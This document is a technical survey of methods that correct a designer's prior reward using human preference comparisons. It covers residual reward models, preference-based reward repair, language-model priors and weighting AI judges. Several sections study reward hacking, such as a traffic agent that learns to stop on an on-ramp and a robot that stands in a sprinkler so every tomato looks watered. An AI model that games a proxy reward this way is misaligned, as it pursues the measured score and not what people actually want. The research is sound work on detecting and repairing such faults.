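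The conflict test also allows for the designer's stated standard deviation of 0.5, which greatly widens the difference between the sample sizes needed to detect large and small errors. Five comparisons detect an error of 3 with 88% probability, but detecting an error of 1 with 80% probability takes about 10,000. An error of 1 is only two prior standard deviations, so as comparisons accumulate, z approaches 2.0, barely above the cut-off of 1.96.

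A wrong prior shifts the estimate most when there are few comparisons, which is also when the exact conflict test is less likely to detect it. If the prior is off by 1, it shifts the estimate by about 0.5 after 20 comparisons, and the test would flag the error in only 28% of samples. After 500 comparisons, the test flags it about half the time, but the shift has fallen to 0.04.

An error of 1 doesn't change the robot's decision when the designer guesses 2, but it can when the designer expects a close result. Suppose the designer guesses 0.6, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the truth is −0.4. The designer then expects about 65% of people to choose the faster delivery, but only 40% do.

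With the prior, the robot will hurry after 20 comparisons if at least eight people choose the faster delivery, which happens in 59% of samples. A majority chooses the faster delivery in only 13%. A low count triggers the conflict test only if six or fewer people choose the faster delivery, and the robot would already slow down in those cases, so dropping the prior whenever the test flags it doesn't correct any wrong decisions.

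The test works far better against a large error. If the designer guesses 2 and the true value is −1, a robot that always uses the prior hurries in more than 90% of samples. If the company drops the prior whenever the test flags it, a majority for speed misleads the robot in fewer than 1% of samples.

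## Experiments that correct a designer's reward with human comparisons

Dropping the designer's prior after a failed conflict test worked well when the error was large, but the delivery robot had only one unknown quantity, and everybody compared the same kinds of delivery. A reward function for a robot arm or a traffic controller scores every moment of behaviour and steers the agent, so it also affects which behaviour people compare. Two research groups have started learners from badly wrong reward functions of this kind and used comparisons to learn a correction, which they add to the designer's reward. They disagree about how well a plain correction works.

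### A correction on top of a fixed reward

Cao and colleagues call their design a residual reward model. If r₀(s, a) is the prior reward for taking action a in state s, the agent receives

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The prior reward r₀ stays fixed. Three small neural networks produce the residual correction r′ and are fitted to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Their inputs include the value of r₀, so they can learn a rule such as "subtract more where the prior is high".

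The design follows from Bayes' rule with the normal prior described earlier, centred on r₀. If that prior has variance σ², the most probable correction minimises

−log p(data | r₀ + r′) + r′² / (2σ²)

The first term is the summed cross-entropy loss, and the second penalises departures from the designer's reward. In the experiments, however, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a tanh function, which keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every step. This is in effect a different prior, because a normal prior makes larger corrections steadily less plausible, whereas the bound allows any correction smaller than 1 in size and rules out larger ones. Without a penalty in the loss, the prior cannot strengthen as comparisons accumulate, but no amount of feedback can fix an error too large for the bound.

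The bound's effect depends on how the designer spreads the reward over time. Suppose each delivery is a single step, and the fast one earns 2 and the slow one 0. Even the largest possible corrections leave the fast delivery slightly ahead, so the robot will always hurry. If the designer instead spreads the 2 over 50 steps, at 0.04 a step, a correction of less than 0.1 a step can reverse the ranking.

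The researchers tested the design on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot arm presses a button, opens a door, unlocks a door or sweeps a puck into a hole. Two involve walking, and two repeat the button and puck tasks with camera images as input. The scripted teacher compared 50-step segments, giving 10,000 answers for the puck tasks, 5,000 for each of the other arm tasks, 1,000 for one walking task and 500 for the other. Learners with a prior generally outperformed PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

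Much of the agents' success came from the correction learned from human comparisons. On two of the arm tasks, agents trained on a prior reward alone never got above 60% success, while adding the correction brought them to 100%. On the camera tasks, success with the prior reward alone stayed near zero.

Keeping the prior fixed also helped. With a reward learned from demonstrations as a fixed prior, Cao and colleagues reached 100% success on the button task. When they instead retrained that reward on comparisons, success levelled off at 20%. They found that the training signal almost vanished when they switched the network's loss function, so the reward stopped changing.

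GPT-5 wrote a plausible but misleading prior reward for a two-legged walker. It correctly identified forward speed, upright posture and height as important, but added them together. The true reward multiplies speed and posture terms, so good posture can't make up for standing still. Under GPT-5's reward, a motionless walker at the right height gets half of the maximum. The correction first had to cancel the incentive to stand still, and the learner improved more slowly than with a simple penalty for leaning over.

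### Reversing a negated prior

The most extreme prior was the hand-written formula with its sign reversed, which rewarded the arm for staying away from the button. An agent could not learn the task from this prior alone, but with the correction it reached 100% success. The negated prior supplied most of the reward for the first 30,000 steps (about 300 comparisons). By 50,000 steps (about 500 comparisons), the combined reward ranked nearly every pair correctly, and the correction soon outweighed the prior.

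A correction between −1 and 1 can overcome a negated prior only if the range of the prior's values, w, is small enough. Negating the prior puts the worst step above the best by w, and the correction can shift the difference between two steps by at most 2. It can therefore put the best step back on top only if w is below 2. Fully restoring the original difference takes a shift of 2w, so w must be below 1.

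The paper describes the scale of the prior in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers subtract the prior's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Values would then commonly span about four units, from two standard deviations below the mean to two above, which is too wide for a full reversal. The appendix describes a gentler rule:

N(x) = x / max(1, standard deviation of x)

This rule shrinks a prior that varies too much and leaves other priors unchanged. The hand-written priors are negative distances with sizes between about 0.01 and 1, and the appendix says the rule changed none of the reported experiments. If so, the correction could be large enough to reverse the prior. A designer who used the main text's rule, or wrote a reward on a larger scale without rescaling it, might not get the same result.

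A negated prior is also easier to correct than most wrong priors. It contains the same information as the original formula, and almost any comparison between a segment near the button and one farther away reveals the error. Because the correction takes the prior's value as an input, it mainly has to learn that low values are good.

Even so, the learner with the negated prior improved more slowly than PEBBLE on the door-unlocking task. It overcame the prior, but having no prior would have been better. The negated prior's effect therefore depends on the task, although Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, in an earlier version of the work, *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the priors that improve performance.

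The residual learner also worked with a prior that returned random values on the same scale as the correction. With a prior of zero, it learned more slowly at first than PEBBLE, which begins with unsupervised exploration that the residual learner skips.

### Mistaken answers and five volunteers

Cao and colleagues also made the scripted teacher unreliable on the button task. In one version, the teacher followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it erred mostly when the two options were close in quality. In the others, it reversed 10% or 15% of its answers at random. The table gives the final success rates.

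| Prior reward | Bradley–Terry noise | 10% of answers reversed | 15% of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written formula | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language model's code | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The first column uses PEBBLE as the underlying algorithm, while the other two use MRN and longer training, so only comparisons within a column are fair. A good prior clearly protects a learner against mistaken answers, probably in part because reversed answers can change the reward only as much as the bound on the correction allows.

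The same protection could harm a learner whose prior is wrong. A reversed answer agrees with a negated prior, so mistaken answers would support the prior's error. The table includes only priors that were roughly right, and the researchers report no test that combines a negated prior with mistaken answers.

Only one experiment used human judgements to train the reward. Five volunteers watched pairs of animations of a robot arm opening a window and chose the better one. They supplied 20 comparisons every 10,000 steps, or 400 in all. With a prior that rewarded moving the hand towards the object, the learner improved faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

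The interface showed each segment's total reward as a hint for close calls, so the answers were not fully independent of the true reward. In the examples Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers chose the segment with the lower total, perhaps because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The prior in this study was sensible, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can correct a bad one. The researchers also trained policies with simulated comparisons and moved them onto a physical arm. After 600,000 training steps, the residual learner picked up and moved a cube in 85% of trials, while PEBBLE did so in none.

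### Proxies that fail once an agent optimises them

A designer's reward often matches what people want in ordinary situations but stops matching when an agent optimizes it hard. Rewards that are wrong everywhere are rare. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

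In the traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy among human-like drivers, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the reference data contain almost no evidence about it.

A negated reward correlates negatively with the true reward, so it isn't a proxy by this definition. The test with the negated formula therefore involves a different kind of error from reward hacking.

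Laidlaw and colleagues measured the damage in several simulators. The next table gives the median true reward from five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows. The runs in the last column add a penalty for leaving the states and actions that the reference policy usually visits.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
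| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic planning | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty comes from a theorem. Measure each policy's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

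χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If the new policy concentrates on one-fifth of the reference behaviour and visits it five times as often, χ² is 4. With r = 0.8, the proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. A weaker correlation demands a heavier penalty.

Nobody knows r in practice, because the true reward is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the one that earned the most true reward, which a designer could not do without further feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is more cautious and trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The paper also points out that the correlation gives no information about states and actions that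 the reference policy never visits.

Testing a prior reward for conflict with human comparisons can reveal a fault only if some of the comparisons include the behaviour that the prior would lead an agent to adopt. If a traffic company asked people to compare ordinary stretches of driving, for example, their answers would mostly agree with a reward for speed, and the prior would pass the test.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

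Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect such comparisons on purpose. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats five steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is at first the designer's proxy.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy.
3. Ask for a comparison of every pair that contains one run of each.
4. Separate the pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, according to the answers, from those it ranks wrongly.
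5. Fit a correction, g, to all the comparisons so far and add it to the proxy.

If the agent has learned from the proxy reward to block an on-ramp, the first round compares that behaviour with ordinary driving. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well. In the experiments, one reference policy imitated government lockdown decisions, and others imitated a few demonstrations of driving or insulin dosing.

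The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = preference loss
+ λ × average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs the proxy ranked correctly
+ λ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs the proxy ranked wrongly

Here g(A) is the total correction over run A. The preference loss makes the repaired reward fit the answers. The first penalty discourages changes to runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The second discourages changes to the run people preferred, so the learner fixes a wrong ranking mainly by lowering the score of the rejected run.

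How the learner divides the correction matters once there is a third kind of delivery. Suppose the designer's proxy gives a fast delivery 2, a medium one 1 and a slow one 0. The reference policy delivers slowly, and 70% of people prefer its delivery to the fast one. To fit that result, the learner must rate the slow delivery 0.85 above the fast one, a shift of 2.85. If it splits the shift equally, the fast delivery falls to about 0.58 and the slow one rises to about 1.43, so the robot delivers slowly and never tries the medium speed. If it takes the whole shift from the fast delivery, the fast delivery falls to −0.85 and the slow one stays at 0. The robot then tries the medium speed, and people can compare it with the slow one.

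Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider a choice among n actions where the proxy reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second. They prove that their method can find the best action after one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average.

The paper also gives a case in which the method gets stuck. Suppose people prefer medium deliveries to slow ones but like very slow deliveries best, and the proxy ranks very slow deliveries last. The proxy already ranks medium above slow, so the penalties discourage any further change, and the robot never tries a very slow delivery. The method works best when the proxy is optimistic, meaning it never scores anything below its true reward.

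The penalties weaken over time so that the comparisons can override this assumption. The researchers set λ to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, so λ is 0.1 after 100 such pairs and 0.01 after 1,000.

### Results on four reward-hacking tasks

The experiments used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward in the grid also gives the robot credit for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. A simulated rater answered comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.

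Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The pandemic comparisons paired each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other. A person could hardly compare whole simulated pandemics 6,241 times in every round, and because the comparisons reuse the same 158 runs, they cover less behaviour than 6,241 comparisons of separate runs would.

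After two rounds, reward repair performed much better than every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. Over nine runs per method, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on each of those three tasks. No alternative significantly beat it once comparisons had begun. Its policies outperformed the reference policies on all four tasks.

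Learning from scratch was often unstable. On the tomato task, after about 1,800 comparisons, the data included many pairs in which people preferred the run that visited more tomatoes. The learned reward therefore counted every visit to a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first. The resulting policy kept returning to a single tomato.

Reward repair also outperformed a policy trained on the unchanged proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty. Such a penalty relies on the reference policy being fairly good, because it keeps the agent close to that policy.

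Two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether it matters, tested the loss and the choice of comparisons separately. With the ordinary preference loss, reward repair was less stable and earned less reward on all four tasks. On the tomato task, it overvalued whatever the reference policy did and stopped exploring, much like the robot that settles on slow deliveries. Giving the three-term loss to a residual learner that chose its comparisons differently was enough only on the traffic task.

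Removing one of the two penalties made a difference only on the pandemic and insulin tasks. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more on the pandemic task, and the penalty on preferred runs mattered more on the insulin task.

Replacing half of the comparisons with pairs of runs from the current policy generally slowed learning, although it eventually gave better results on the pandemic task. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one barely changed performance. The reference policy has to behave differently from the agent, and on these tasks even an untrained policy did so.

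### Other proxies and noisier answers

The insulin proxy is not optimistic, because it penalises good treatment for being expensive, and reward repair still did best there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also built three new proxies to test the assumption:

- On the tomato task, a proxy that punished visits to three of the nine tomatoes took more comparisons to repair, but performance eventually came close to the best possible.
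- On the traffic task, a proxy without any reward for speed needed only one round.
- On the pandemic task, a proxy with a penalty for critical cases 20 times too small was also repairable.

The pandemic proxy is a doubtful test because a smaller penalty can only raise the reward, which seems to make the proxy optimistic by the researchers' own definition.

The method needs a proxy that contains some useful information. When the researchers started from a randomly initialised neural network on the tomato task, reward repair did not get close to the best performance. They recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

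The experiments included noisier answers only on the tomato task, where the simulated rater's rationality parameter was reduced. Lowering it from 1 to about 0.9 had no visible effect. Halving it, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%, reduced performance. This noise mainly affects pairs whose options are close in value to the rater, so it is milder than reversing answers at random. Neither kind of noise represents raters who share a misunderstanding.

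A repaired reward can also fail under further training. On the insulin task, performance fell when the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training did not lower performance.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a variant of their method that switches to a more informative pair of policies whenever comparing the agent with the reference policy would reveal too little. If the return is a weighted sum of known features, this variant's total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound doesn't apply to the version in the main experiments, which never switches.

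For the version without switching, a different theorem shows that if the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The agent's policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so that reward never ranks a run of the reference policy above one of the agent's. Raters have already compared all of those runs, and the repaired reward agrees with every answer, so the raters must have found the agent's runs at least as good.

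The proof requires raters who answer without noise and judge a run by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, but the simulated raters were noisy and judged total reward. The guarantee is also modest, especially if the reference policy is random.

### Why a plain correction worked in one study and not the other

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a residual reward model as one alternative, and it did poorly on the tomato task even after many comparisons. They found that the proxy sent the robot past three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. Raters preferred the runs that visited more of these tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid. The next policy stayed there, so the next comparisons covered the same few squares. The robot never saw the tomatoes in the other half of the grid, so no comparison could show that they were worth visiting.

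The negated button formula had a larger error, but it was much easier to detect. The formula was wrong in the same way everywhere, so comparisons of aimless early movements were enough to reveal it. Cao and colleagues also drew their segments from a stored record of earlier behaviour, which included movements from before the agent had learned to pursue the prior. Their ordinary priors already moved the robot towards the goal, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this explains the good results on robot arms.

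Differences in implementation may have contributed to the residual model's failure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies with another algorithm and, on most tasks, asked for comparisons of whole runs instead of 50-step segments. They kept the tanh bound on the residual model's correction but don't mention rescaling the proxy or using its value as an input to the correction. If a proxy's rewards were much larger than 1 per step, the bounded correction could not have cancelled them. The results therefore show that this version of a residual model fails on reward-hacking tasks, but not that the choice of comparisons is the only cause.

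The delivery company could avoid the same trap by including a known slow delivery in each pair, so that people can reject hurrying altogether.

### How the prior's weight is set

Neither method adjusts the prior's weight according to how much people's comparisons conflict with it. In a residual reward model, that weight depends on the prior's scale relative to the bound, and that ratio stays the same whether people contradict five of the prior's rankings or 500. The learner can still overrule the prior by fitting a large correction, but it doesn't use the contradictions as evidence that the prior is less reliable on questions nobody has answered.

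Reward repair does sort comparisons by whether the proxy ranked them correctly, but λ unexpectedly rises when the proxy gets more of them wrong. In a first round of 361 comparisons, λ would be about 0.03 if the proxy ranked 325 correctly and about 0.28 if it ranked only 36 correctly, so the penalties would be nine times heavier for the worse proxy. Dynamic borrowing would instead reduce the worse proxy's influence. The heavier penalties still let the learner lower the scores of rejected runs, but they keep its scores for preferred runs closer to the proxy's.

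Other methods discount a reward for different reasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward's influence where several value estimates or several simulated annotators disagree. This method would miss a wrong prior that all the estimates share.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a newer robot-learning method, comes closer to judging the prior by the comparisons. It has a language model write four candidate formulas in each of five rounds and keeps the one that predicts the most comparisons correctly. This selection depends only on rankings, so it doesn't penalise a formula for being in the wrong units. *CoRe* then adds a learned correction and limits both the formula and the correction to between −0.5 and 0.5.

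Revising the reward formula greatly improved success on some tasks. Without the correction, two revisions raised the success rate at sweeping a puck into a hole from 36% to 93%. On a hammering task, the revised formula alone reached 54%, the correction alone 49%, and the two together 98%. The full method averaged 99% across seven robot-arm tasks.

A vision-language model supplied all the comparisons. It preferred the video that came closer to completing the task 51.5% of the time, preferred the other video 15% of the time and otherwise gave no preference. About 23% of its stated preferences were therefore wrong, though many of those may have been close calls. The method also selects only the best of the four available formulas, so if all four share a mistake, it keeps one at full strength and relies on the correction to fix the mistake.

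## Trust rules tested on priors of unknown quality

Researchers in neighbouring fields have tested rules that use data to decide how far to trust a prior of unknown quality. Most of these tests involve regressions, surveys or searches rather than agents, but the problems are similar in important ways to the reward learner's.

### Priors written by a language model

Zou and Liu gave language models a description of a regression problem, such as predicting the price of a house from its size, age and location. They asked for a best guess and a standard deviation for each feature's coefficient, then combined these priors with 20 to 100 observations.

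A regression coefficient in the audit corresponds to a reward weight. The parallel is exact for the audit's problems with yes-or-no outcomes, which use logistic regression, because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between two behaviours' features when the reward is a weighted sum of those features. However, the audit has no agent that acts on the result, and the learner never chooses its own data.

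The language models' guesses contained some information. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. With 20 observations, a language-model prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best prior centred on zero. The reduction was 2.2% with 50 observations and had disappeared by 100.

In three problems built from formulas in physics and economics, the language model gave every relevant feature a weight with the right sign and every irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero. The magnitudes of the weights were less accurate, so a designer who asks a language model for reward weights should probably rely more on their signs than on their magnitudes.

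The priors' stated standard deviations were unreliable. The 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem and the model. Any rule for trusting such a prior must therefore use information other than its stated standard deviations.

### Three ways to decide how far to trust it

The first rule keeps the language model's guesses but replaces its standard deviations with a single value, τ, for all the coefficients. The learner chooses the τ that makes the data most probable. If the features vary independently, the solution is

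τ² = average squared distance between guesses and estimates − σ²/n, or 0 if that is negative

Here the estimates come from the data alone, and each has variance σ²/n. If the guesses differ from the estimates by no more than noise would explain, τ is zero and the learner adopts the guesses outright. If they differ by much more, τ is large and the learner gives the guesses almost no weight.

This data-set scale follows the same principle as the commensurate prior, but it uses several differences instead of one. In the case of the designer with nine correct beliefs and a wrong one about speed, a single mixture weight left the robot hurrying, whereas a common data-set scale gives τ = 0.86 and an estimate of −0.16 for speed, so the robot slows down. The drawback is that the designer's share in each of the estimates for the nine correct beliefs falls from 61% to 35%.

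In the audit, giving each coefficient its own scale around the language model's guess never helped significantly. On a diabetes dataset, this method produced 5.2% more error than a prior centred on zero with one common scale. Each separate scale again depends on a single observed difference, so the robot would treat all nine correct beliefs as certain. Similar overconfidence showed up in the audit, where the method's 90% intervals contained only 16% to 34% of the true coefficients with 20 observations.

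The second rule is a hard gate, which either accepts or rejects the whole prior. The learner first estimates the coefficients with a weak prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It accepts the language model's prior if

distance from the guesses to these estimates ≤ distance from zero to these estimates

The guesses must be closer to the estimates than guessing zero for everything would be. If they are, the learner uses the language model's prior as stated. Otherwise it keeps the weak prior.

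The gate rejects the designer's prior belief about speed if 15 of 20 people choose the faster delivery and accepts it if 16 do. That one different answer raises the estimate from 0.87 to 1.73.

The third rule mixes the language model's prior with the weak prior and updates their weights by marginal likelihood, as described earlier. With the robot's earlier mixture, the same extra answer moves the estimate only from 1.35 to 1.60.

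### A prior that is wrong on purpose

To measure the harm from a bad prior, Zou and Liu drew ten random sets of true coefficients for a yes-or-no problem, so a language model could not have known them. The table shows how much higher each method's log-loss (cross-entropy on new cases) was than the weak prior's, which was 0.630 with 20 observations.

| How the learner used the language model's prior | 20 observations | 35 | 50 |
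|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| With the data-set scale | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| In the evidence-weighted mixture | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With 20 observations, the scale set from the data cut the harm about four-fold, and the mixture roughly halved what remained. These figures depend on the weak prior used for comparison. Its standard deviation of 1 suited the true coefficients well, since theirs was 0.6. Compared with a weak prior twice as wide, only the prior used as stated did detectable harm.

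Even with 50 observations, the mixture did not clearly reject the bad guesses, leaving a weight of about 0.54 on the language model's component. Much of the mixture's protection seems to come from the width of that component. On the four main regression benchmarks, the mixture's prediction error was within 0.001 of the error from the data-set scale alone.

Caution sacrificed little of the gain when the prior was good. The mixture kept 88% of the best available gain on the diabetes data and 92% on the New York sales. The benchmarks gave every method the true amount of noise in the data, but the best method on each stayed the best when Zou and Liu estimated the noise instead. Unknown noise is a harder problem for a reward learner that also estimates the rationality parameter, because it can then attribute the effects of a wrong prior to careless raters.

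### Eighteen outside problems

Zou and Liu chose the form of the gate after seeing their six benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not test it fairly. They then fixed the gate and a rule for selecting new data sets before downloading any. The rule yielded 18 distinct problems, each with four to ten features, which they tested with a small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

With 20 observations, the language model's prior improved on the best prior centred on zero in six problems, by between 1.7% and 7.4%. In eight more, it ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. In the other four, it increased the error by between 8.8% and 57%.

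The next table shows five of these problems with 20 observations. The first two columns of figures compare the language model's guesses with the best prior centred on zero, and negative numbers mean the guesses did better. Regret is how much a rule's error exceeded the lowest error among the weak prior, the stated prior, the gate and the mixture.

| Problem | Prior as stated | With the data-set scale | How often the gate accepted it | Gate's regret | Mixture's regret |
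|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | −4.7% | −8.5% | 97.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Simulated throat-cancer data | −2.9% | +4.4% | 2.5% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Humidity from air sensors | +17.5% | +4.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Votes in US counties | +8.8% | +4.7% | 67.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Simulated pollen data | +57.4% | +1.9% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The gate's worst regret over all the outside tests was 13.9%, and the mixture's was 7.5%. Both came from the throat-cancer data, where the prior was helpful but both rules relied on it too little. The gate's regret was so high because the learner fell back on the weak prior after rejecting the language model's. The best prior centred on zero would have been a better fallback, with only about 3% more error than the rejected prior.

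The gate made the opposite mistake on the humidity data. Two features nearly determine humidity, so the true coefficients are large, with a combined length of about 1.9. The guesses missed by 1.05, so they were closer to the truth than zero was, and the gate accepted them every time. But a closer guess is guaranteed to improve on zero only if the two priors are equally wide, and it can do harm if its prior is too narrow. The gate used the language model's standard deviations, which averaged about 0.15 in the three formula-based problems, compared with 1 for the weak prior.

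The gate also rejected some wrong priors that were still useful. Zou and Liu reversed the signs of the four most important coefficients in the good prior for the diabetes data. The gate's acceptance rate fell from 84% to 6%, but the altered prior still predicted better than the weak prior, with an error of 0.898 against 0.989.

None of the three rules can detect a bias that the prior shares with the data. For instance, if a language model and the raters both favour confident answers, their agreement will make the prior look reliable.

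### Why asking again doesn't help

Zou and Liu asked a language model the same question 20 times and averaged the answers, as a designer who doubts a single answer might do. The average was no closer to the truth than a single answer on any of the three benchmarks they checked.

Averaging reduces error only if the mistakes differ. In the audit, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated questions, reworded questions or models from different companies. If K answers have the same error variance and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of their average is

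variance of one answer × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.95, the typical error falls by about 2%. With independent errors it would fall by 78%.

Treating the answers as independent also makes the learner overconfident. If 20 copies of the designer's belief each had a standard deviation of 0.5, adding their precisions would give a standard deviation of 0.11. At the 30% split, the prior would then be worth about 380 comparisons instead of 19. When Zou and Liu combined 20 real answers this way on the diabetes data, the share of true coefficients inside the 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10%.

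Much of the shared error arises because the models tend to estimate how the outcome changes with a feature when the other features change too, whereas a regression coefficient holds them fixed. If fast deliveries are usually loud, a language model's estimate might reflect how people feel about typical fast deliveries when the designer wants the value of speed alone. This mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error in one of the California housing benchmarks. Zou and Liu explained the distinction in the prompt and supplied the correlations between features, but this barely helped.

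### Language-model priors over people's choices

The work closest to preference learning is *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), which asked a language model to predict what a person values, then updated the prediction as the person made choices. It modeled those choices with the multinomial logit, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options.

Reward weights have no natural units, so the researchers asked the language model for trade-offs in money. For a Swiss traveller choosing between trains and a car, the model output how many francs the person would pay to save an hour. The program multiplied this by the weight on one franc to get the weight on an hour. A robot designer could similarly ask how many minutes of delay people would accept to avoid a loud motor.

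Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people from each. Before the learner had seen any choices, the language-model prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero. The largest gain was on London journeys, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%.

That baseline was unusually weak. On the London data it did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. The prior's confidence was also less reliable than its rankings. Among Chinese car buyers, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 43.6% while log-loss got slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant amount.

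The accuracy advantage shrank quickly. On three data sets, it disappeared after the learner saw one choice. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained after the last choice that everybody made.

The researchers also measured how many people they would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. They fitted priors to the choices of increasing numbers of other people and recorded when these priors began to outperform the language model's. By log-loss, the language model's prior was as good as one fitted to about 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it matched one fitted to about six people at most, except on beer. This measure accounts for the prior's errors, unlike an effective sample size calculated from the prior's standard deviation.

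A language model's stated ranges were again far too narrow. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the learner adapted to people's choices as quickly as it did with a fixed standard deviation of 1. That divides the prior's precision by 256, so the same widening would reduce the robot designer's prior from the equivalent of 19 comparisons to less than a tenth of one.

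The table shows the effect of the width on the Swiss data. Lower log-loss is better.

| Source of the prior's width | Log-loss before any choices | After six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges stated by the language model | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| The same ranges, 16 times wider | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight repeated answers | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Fixed standard deviation of 1 | 0.853 | 0.624 |

Setting the prior's width from the spread of eight answers gave the best start, but made the prior too narrow to learn from. How much a language model's answers vary has little to do with how wrong they are. Averaging the eight answers while keeping the standard deviation at 1 also made the log-loss slightly worse at every stage.

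*Agentic-Priors* has no trust rule. It sets the prior's standard deviation to 1, a value chosen using a separate group of Swiss travellers, and keeps it for every person and data set, however strongly the choices contradict the prior. Another experiment in the paper suggests that a better standard deviation would help. The researchers kept the language model's guesses but took the spread and correlations from a survey of other people. On the credit-card data, this raised accuracy after 11 choices from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the 77.9% of a prior based entirely on the survey.

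They also gave the past choices to the language model and had it predict the next one directly. This was never significantly more accurate than explicit updating before the first choice, and on four data sets it fell further behind as choices accumulated, because explicit updating made better use of them.

### Weighting an AI judge against human labels

Developers often ask a language model to judge thousands of answers and ask people to judge only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. For an average score, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give the estimate as

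average human score + λ × (average AI score on items without human labels − average AI score on items with them)

The weight λ sets how much the AI judge's scores count. If the judge scores everything one point too high, the error appears in both AI averages and cancels. With a fixed λ and a random sample of items for people to label, a bad judge therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A wrong prior reward biases the estimate, so choosing its weight takes more care.

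A reward learner could use its prior reward to predict people's answers to thousands of pairs, then correct the predictions with human comparisons. The prior helps only if its predictions differ between pairs. If a prior from the robot's designer predicts 88% for every pair, its average prediction is the same for the pairs people compared as for the rest, so it contributes nothing.

The variance is smallest when

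λ = covariance of human and AI scores / (variance of AI scores × (1 + n/N))

where n is the number of items with human labels and N the number without. The learner has to estimate the covariance from the n human labels, and this is where small samples cause trouble.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the human and AI scores. If 50 of 1,000 items have human labels, a judge at 0.4 makes those labels as informative as about 81 human labels alone. At 0.2, where Arawjo advises giving up on the judge, they are as informative as about 62.

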